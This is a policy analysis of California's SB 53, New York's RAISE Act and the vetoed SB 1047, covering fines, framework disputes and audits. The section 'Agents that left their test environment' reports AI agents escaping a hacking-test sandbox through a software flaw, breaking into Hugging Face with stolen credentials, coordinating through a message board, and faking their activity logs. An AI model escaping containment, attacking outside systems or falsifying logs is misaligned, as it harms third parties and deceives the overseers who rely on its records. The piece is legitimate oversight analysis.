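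For a company that has just reached the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The share is far smaller for the leading companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

A more useful comparison is between the fine and what a company could gain by breaking the law. Suppose a new model will bring in 2% of that $20 billion, and a test promised in the framework would delay its launch by a week. The delay would cost about $7.7 million in revenue, nearly eight times the largest fine for skipping the test. The real loss would be smaller because some customers would buy a week later, but a company that cared only about the fine would still have little reason to wait.

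New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The higher fine for repeat violations is sensible, but it is only 0.015% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. In both states, the fine probably matters less than the lawsuit. A court finding that a developer had broken its own safety promises would worry business customers and investors, and help anyone else who wanted to sue.

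### New York's specialist office

California divides the work among its Attorney General, Office of Emergency Services and Department of Technology, none of which can make rules about frameworks.

New York is giving most of the work to the new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, but the state's Attorney General will still bring the lawsuits. The office's rulemaking power could prevent some of the disputes that California has had. For example, if a developer's framework can be read two ways, the office could probably require the developer to publish which reading it intends before relying on either.

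Large developers will each pay a share of the office's costs. If the office cost $5 million a year and split the bill equally among five to ten companies, each would pay $500,000 to $1 million. A company that obeyed the law could therefore pay as much in fees each year as California's largest fine for a single violation. The fees would also give the regulator income that doesn't depend on how often it wins in court.

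### What companies published

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all had safety frameworks online in 2026, but it is much harder to say whether the companies followed them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

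The Midas Project, a small non-profit that compares companies' conduct with their published promises, has done most of the public checking. Gallagher wrote for the group, which is a party to the disputes it describes, so its conclusions warrant some caution. But its evidence is mostly the companies' own documents, which anyone can read.

One of its cases concerns Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The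 spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Deep Think gets more computing time per question. But the promise in Google's framework covers a large increase in performance whatever the cause, and Google's second answer implies that it had results it hadn't published. If the update counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model, which Google's own framework determines, SB 53 required Google to publish a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessments on the day of release.

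### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute began less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be able to help cause significant harm through hacking. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level.

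These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

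The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher, commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

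If the Attorney General sued, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If a high cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise, and its sincere belief in another reading would not be a defence. If the safeguards were required only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself cannot measure reliably, which would be very difficult.

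The state could also claim that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI says in the safety report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. This claim looks weaker than the first because OpenAI disclosed the problem in the same document, which makes it harder to call the report misleading, and because the good-faith exception would apply.

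OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute. SB 53 allowed it to add the words about long-range autonomy to its framework and publish the new version, with a reason for the change, within 30 days. Instead, it put its interpretation in the safety report, in effect changing the rule while releasing the model that the rule was meant to restrain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". On this point, the group's argument is stronger than OpenAI's, whichever reading of the framework is right.

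Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting. New York's office could consider adopting such a rule.

The case also shows a problem with attaching legal consequences to test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, has written that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a possible fine and lawsuit can only add to the pressure, especially when the test is as uncertain as the one for long-range autonomy.

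When Nolan asked about the complaint, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling on the dispute appears to have followed.

### Missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second, simpler allegation. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, partly to meet SB 53. Under this framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It assigns the model a tier from one to three for each kind, and the tier determines which protective measures OpenAI must take.

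OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the risks. The cards instead used the older Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

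A state lawyer would find this case easier than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because showing that a tier is missing doesn't require measuring autonomy. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, it may have followed the framework but failed to summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports, which is a separate violation. The summary requirement probably doesn't cover harmful manipulation, which is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

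OpenAI's best defence is that its Preparedness Framework assessments serve the same purpose under another name. That is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons. It fails for loss of control, the risk that mattered most in 2026, if the older framework doesn't assess it.

The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations, because the penalty clause does not define a method. It would be $3 million if the court counted one violation per release, and $12 million if it counted one per missing tier, for a total of 12. Neither sum would be large for OpenAI, but the difference shows how much the first court decision on SB 53 could affect the law's force in practice.

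### Agents that left their test environment

The year's most serious known incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public download, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

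KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack began with a test of how good OpenAI's models were at hacking. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

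Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

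### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later added that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The legal position is less clear. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the definition of a critical safety incident. Only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, because the other three require harm that the attack did not cause.

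The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found secret messages and agents that had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs clearly deceives the developer. The emergency office had given its answer more than two weeks before these findings became public.

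The remaining condition, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack, an intrusion at a software company, injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. A company or a court could reasonably find that the condition was met or that it was not. A reporting duty should not depend on a question like this, because officials would need the details of the incident to answer it.

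Even if the duty had applied, the state would have learned very little from OpenAI's report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If it learned on 16 July, its report would have been due on 31 July, ten days after it told the public. The report would also have been confidential, and a few sentences would have satisfied the duty.

California might also have learned something from the summaries of risk from internal use, because OpenAI was using these models in-house. It is not public whether any summary mentioned the test, but OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack.

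### How the facts came out

Almost everything the public knows about these incidents came from sources other than mandatory reports.

| What the public learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI, 21 July |
| The agents had communicated through a message board | OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, August |
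| Agents had faked parts of their logs | Investigation by METR and Redwood Research, late August |
| OpenAI had missed early warning signs | OpenAI's technical report, August |
| OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reporting by Reuters |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside systems | The two companies |

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outside investigators in and for publishing a technical report in which it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

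But OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore shows a good deal about what the agents did, but readers can't use it to judge what a regulator would most want to know, which is whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the agents sooner.

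Voluntary disclosures also don't show how common such incidents are. At the time of KQED's July report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. Meta has since disclosed one too. The others may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new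 lawsuit*, 2026).

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

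The title page of the complaint cites two older and much broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the community. SB 53 could still matter, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. The older laws clearly appeal to the state because they let it seek court orders that make a company change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

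States without any frontier AI law can also investigate. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena to OpenAI over the attack, after joining other states in a letter demanding information from the company. Opponents of special AI laws can fairly cite this as evidence that general law already covers serious failures. But both states began investigating after the attack became public, and general law does little to reveal incidents that are not yet known.

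The lawsuit may also discourage companies from disclosing their mistakes. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its own and is now being sued over them. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The state had good reasons to sue, but another developer's lawyers might conclude that saying less is safer. A reporting duty that clearly covered escapes would take away that choice.

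### What SB 53 changed

Developers were writing frameworks and system cards before SB 53, and most of what they published in 2026 would probably have appeared without it. The clearest new products of regulation are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says its document explains how its practices align with legal requirements, and that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The Frontier Governance Framework names the European Union's Code of Practice alongside SB 53, so SB 53 was not the only reason for it. It almost certainly covers harmful manipulation because of the European rules.

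The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical incidents. OpenAI published the framework in May, before most of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an investigator can compare what the company said it would do with what it did. This would have been harder if the only relevant documents were internal. But OpenAI's system cards have not included the risk tiers, which are among the few things the new framework added.

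SB 53 has also made it a possible violation of state law for a developer to break its own safety commitments. xAI published its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test in August 2025, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI risked only criticism. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments six months later, it could cite SB 53, and OpenAI had to defend its conduct under that law. This is an improvement, but OpenAI released later models without the promised tiers, so the threat of a fine doesn't seem to have made it very careful.

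The incidents changed the politics more than the law did. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for strengthening SB 53. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The state is also gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, bars that office from including anything in its yearly incident reports that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the office keeps to its view of the Hugging Face attack, its first report could truthfully list no critical safety incidents, even though three companies' models broke into other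 organisations' systems that year.

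## Stricter duties that legislators dropped

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Both bills were much tougher than SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text. The current laws reuse many provisions of these bills, so comparing the laws with the bills shows fairly clearly which duties companies and governors would not accept.

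### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was the first American bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the original bill required developers to determine whether they could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. The absence of a capability is very hard to establish, because a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. By August, legislators had replaced this requirement with a duty to take reasonable care.

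The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol, the forerunner of today's framework. Its protections had to be good enough to meet the developer's duty of reasonable care, and its requirements had to be stated objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has neither rule, and the second would have prohibited much of the vague wording in current frameworks.

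The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, which the bill left to the developer. Developers had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it in-house for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer made the first judgement about risk itself, without needing a licence, and had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first using or releasing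 the model. If the Attorney General disagreed with the judgement, the state could ask a court to halt the release or withdraw the model.

Suppose tests showed that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and that its safeguards blocked 95% of attempts to get that help. A court could have decided under SB 1047 whether the remaining 5% was an unreasonable risk, but under SB 53 it can decide only whether the developer kept its own promises about such a result.

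From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked annually whether the developer was meeting all these duties, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. When a customer bought enough capacity to train a covered model, the provider had to identify the customer, record how it paid, assess whether it planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down its computing. The rules covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, performing 10^26 operations takes about 12 days. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics feared surveillance and the forced sharing of business information between competitors. The second fear was reasonable, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also build AI models, so a smaller laboratory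 might have had to tell a rival what it was about to train.

### Penalties and liability under SB 1047

The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

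But the state could have collected this penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test without causing such harm or danger would not have owed it, whereas SB 53 allows a fine if the developer's framework promised the test. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. For a company about to launch a product, an order to stop would probably have been a bigger threat than the fine.

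To hold a developer liable for a critical harm that its model caused or materially enabled, the state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties, usually by failing to take reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe this new liability somewhat more broadly, as applying to developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harms.

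### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Second, it ignored how a system was used, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Third, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

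He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He did not mention the shutdown duty, liability or open-weight models, which had caused much of the public argument.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its duties depend no more on the context of use. Legislators therefore kept two of the features he had criticised and removed several he had not mentioned, so his stated reasons are a poor guide to what they dropped. His two decisions are still partly consistent, since a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

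Political pressure probably explains more. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to the bill. Several California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*.

Supporters replied that a gap in coverage was a reason to pass the bill and widen it later. The advocacy site California Compute makes this argument and quotes an open letter from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from employees of leading AI companies. The letter called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The supporters' reply is a good answer to the objection about small models. Context also seems to matter less for some of the harms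 in the bill, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous whether its owner sells it as a tutor or as a laboratory assistant.

### How SB 53 became lighter in the summer of 2025

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025, Wiener added the transparency duties but left out SB 1047's liability and its bar on release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing, pointed out that SB 1047 would have required developers to have the ability to shut down their models, while SB 53 would only have made them disclose that ability. The final law does not mention shutdown.

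At that hearing, the committee approved the bill 9–0 and added mandatory outside audits, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. By mid-September, legislators had removed the audits and much else from the bill. The committee's September analysis presents several of the cuts as a response to opponents' concerns.

| Provision | During the summer | Final law |
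|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Size threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million in revenue |
| Attorney General's power to change whom the law covers | Yes | No |
| Theft of model weights | Report it if it could lead to safety risks | Report it only after death or injury |
| Maximum fine for the most serious violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

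The last change made the law stricter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had questioned why the number should be as high as 100, and a spokesman for Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number".

Removing the Attorney General's power was an odd response to the SB 1047 veto. Phillips-Robins and Singer explain that the power would have allowed a threshold based on development cost, company size or benchmark performance instead of training compute alone. The state could have used it to cover some of the smaller, capable models that had worried Newsom.

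The change on stolen weights is also hard to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a model can remove its safeguards by training it. A developer can report a theft without judging how safe the model was, and the reports would have been confidential.

SB 53 also omits the Attorney General's right, included in SB 1047, to see a developer's unredacted safety document on request. The state Chamber of Commerce had argued that no disclosure at all would be better than disclosure with redactions that a company must explain.

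Legislators had little time to examine the rewritten bill. They sent it back to the committee on 11 September because of amendments on the Assembly floor, and the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records a limit of four main witnesses with two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 57 votes to 7. The amendments helped the bill politically. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation looked even weaker once the bill no longer required audits and covered only the biggest companies.

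### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislators made some cuts before the governor was involved. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act required yearly outside audits and included a whistleblower clause, but the version that passed in June 2025 had neither. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the June text, and the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* contains the replacement that became law in March 2026.

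| Provision | Earlier draft | Passed in June 2025 | Law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
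| Court orders against the developer | Yes | Yes | Not in the penalty clause |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as severe | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it entirely, according to MultiState. She objected in her approval memo that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

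The June text required "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" but defined neither term. Legislators could have named the tests and safeguards required, or let an agency do so, but they deleted the standard instead. The final law gives more detail than the June text about the subjects a framework must cover, but it does not specify how safe a model must be.

The June bill's spending test would have applied every duty to laboratories that spend heavily on training but earn little. Route Fifty notes that it would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where developers generally have lower revenue.

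Parts of the 2026 law are broader than the bill it replaced. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new definition of catastrophic risk also drops two limits. The June bill counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of those activities.

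The industry's response changed when the bill was revised. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, had called the earlier version a "clear example" of laws that would slow American progress. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the version Hochul signed. The trade group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), called the law's alignment with California "a positive step". Route Fifty reported that Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said New York had shown California's SB 53 to be "merely a first step". New York's law does go further than California's on deadlines, detail and oversight, but the developer still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

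### Objections to a vague standard of care

*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the June RAISE bill for requiring safeguards "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is". A developer could spend heavily on safety and learn only in court that it had not spent enough. A judge who knows that a disaster happened may also find it hard to accept that the risk had been small.

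Supporters can answer that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. Doctors and engineers work under it even though no statute lists every precaution. SB 1047 also listed four considerations for courts to weigh and required developers to consider federal guidance and industry best practices.

That answer is only partly convincing. Medicine has a long record of cases and professional standards, but nobody has litigated a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so the first few developers would have faced real uncertainty. On the other hand, comparing developers with one another would have favoured any company that did roughly what its competitors did, even if the whole industry was careless.

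Removing the state's standard didn't remove the vagueness either, but moved it into companies' own frameworks, where it protects the developer.

### Objections to liability for other people's misuse

CCIA also says that the June bill would have held developers liable for what third parties did with their models, and that nobody can assess the risk of speculative uses. The first claim overstates the bill, which gave victims no right to sue and imposed fines only for breaking its duties, so a customer's misuse was not in itself a violation. Harm done by someone else also counted only if the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it, for example through better security or a different design.

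If a terrorist had used a model to design a pathogen, and the developer had never tested whether the model's filters stopped such requests, all these conditions might have been met. If the terrorist had used the model only to translate published papers, the conditions probably would not all have been met.

Companies already test for misuse under their own frameworks, so the claim that it is impossible to assess is weak. They can't predict every misuse, but neither bill required them to prevent every harm.

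The objection to the release ban itself has more merit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which means a developer can be liable without having been careless. The June text prohibited creating an unreasonable risk and made no exception for a developer that had tested carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. A defence for careful, good-faith assessments would have dealt with this but made the ban harder to enforce.

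The final law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. The June bill already had almost the same clause, although Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, credit the governor with softening liability in this way.

### Objections about open-weight models

Critics of SB 1047 feared that its shutdown duty would make open release impossible, because a company cannot switch off copies of weights it has published. In the bill as passed, the duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not those on other people's computers.

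The restriction on release was the more serious problem. The developer would have had to consider what people might do by modifying the model, and safeguards are often easy to remove from an open-weight model. In practice, an open model would therefore have had to be reasonably safe without any safeguards. CCIA argues that such rules would force many open projects to close or leave the state, which would hurt the researchers and start-ups that build on them.

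Supporters can reply that few projects come near the thresholds. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model took on its developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million. The developers with the most reason to worry were large companies that offered their most capable models for download, and nobody can reverse those releases.

Both sides have a point. Publishing a model's weights seems unreasonable if the model can seriously help someone make a weapon. But when a model's abilities were uncertain, the bill could have discouraged a useful release because of a danger that later proved not to exist.

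SB 1047 counted modified copies of a model as "derivatives", but its definition, read literally, excluded any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than that. A court might still have held the developer responsible for the original release.

### Objections to fixed rules

The final text of SB 1047 required a state agency to revise the compute threshold by January 2027 and every year after, contrary to the complaint that nobody could update it. A new Board of Frontier Models, with members from industry, academia and the open-source community, had to approve the changes. However, the agency could not lower the $100 million cost requirement, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

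In this respect, SB 1047 was more adaptable than SB 53, whose definitions only the legislature can change. SB 1047's central duty of reasonable care could also have changed with the technology, because what counts as reasonable depends on what developers know at the time. It is difficult to make both main complaints at once, because a legislature can either list exact safeguards, which will go out of date, or require reasonable ones, which leaves developers unsure what to do. An agency that updates detailed rules can reduce both problems, but many opponents of these bills also disliked giving an agency that power.

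### What made a duty contested

Several of SB 1047's duties returned in SB 53 with much less controversy. Developers must publish a safety document, review it every year, report incidents and protect some whistleblowers. None of these duties requires the state to judge whether a model is safe. Legislators in both states dropped stricter duties, including the bar on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to use adequate safeguards. A court would have to decide how much risk is acceptable to enforce either one.

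That standard was more threatening because it came with liability for harm and a power to stop releases, but neither seems to be the underlying reason for the objection. If a developer's own framework bars a release under certain conditions, SB 53 already makes that bar enforceable. Companies have accepted this because they choose the conditions and can change them.

The severity of the penalties also mattered. A company that would fight a court order or a penalty of 30% of its training costs can tolerate a $1 million fine for breaking its own rules. Legislators in both states cut the highest fines by 90%, although California's $10 million maximum had applied only to violations linked to catastrophic harm.

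Audits and theft reports don't fit this pattern. SB 53's summer version set no standard for how safe a model must be, yet legislators still removed its audits. They also narrowed the duty to report stolen weights, even though it only required companies to provide information. Companies evidently also resisted outside scrutiny and the cost of more paperwork. But Illinois made yearly audits compulsory less than a year after California dropped them.

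## Independent audits of safety frameworks

A legislature can let companies write their own safety rules and still require an outside auditor to check that the companies follow them. Many supporters of light regulation accept this kind of audit. Letting the auditor also judge whether the rules are strict enough is more contentious, because someone then has to define "enough", and in the main federal proposals Congress defines it.

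### What an outsider can check

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model only if the model helps with fewer than 10% of a fixed set of requests about making dangerous pathogens. The developer reports a score of 8% and releases the model. An outsider could ask three questions:

1. Did the developer disclose whether an independent assessor took part?
2. Did it run the test as promised, and was the score really 8%?
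3. Is 10% low enough?

Anyone who reads the company's transparency report can answer the first question. Answering the second requires access to the company's records, and perhaps repeating the test. To answer the third, an outsider must also judge how much such a model would help an attacker and how much danger the public should accept. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, compares the last two tasks to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see that the essay is complete and on topic, but judging its argument takes time.

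| Law or bill | Question the outsider must answer | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | None; the developer discloses how far it used outsiders | Anyone the developer chooses, if it wants | No requirement |
| Illinois | Does the developer follow its framework and related duties? | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Does it comply, and is its framework good enough? | Licensed IVO | Every six months |
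| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Does it follow its framework? | Independent auditor | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, and is its framework good enough? | Independent auditor and licensed IVO | Yearly audit; assessment at least every six months |

An IVO, or independent verification organization, is a private assessor that the government has licensed or designated.

### Illinois's yearly audit

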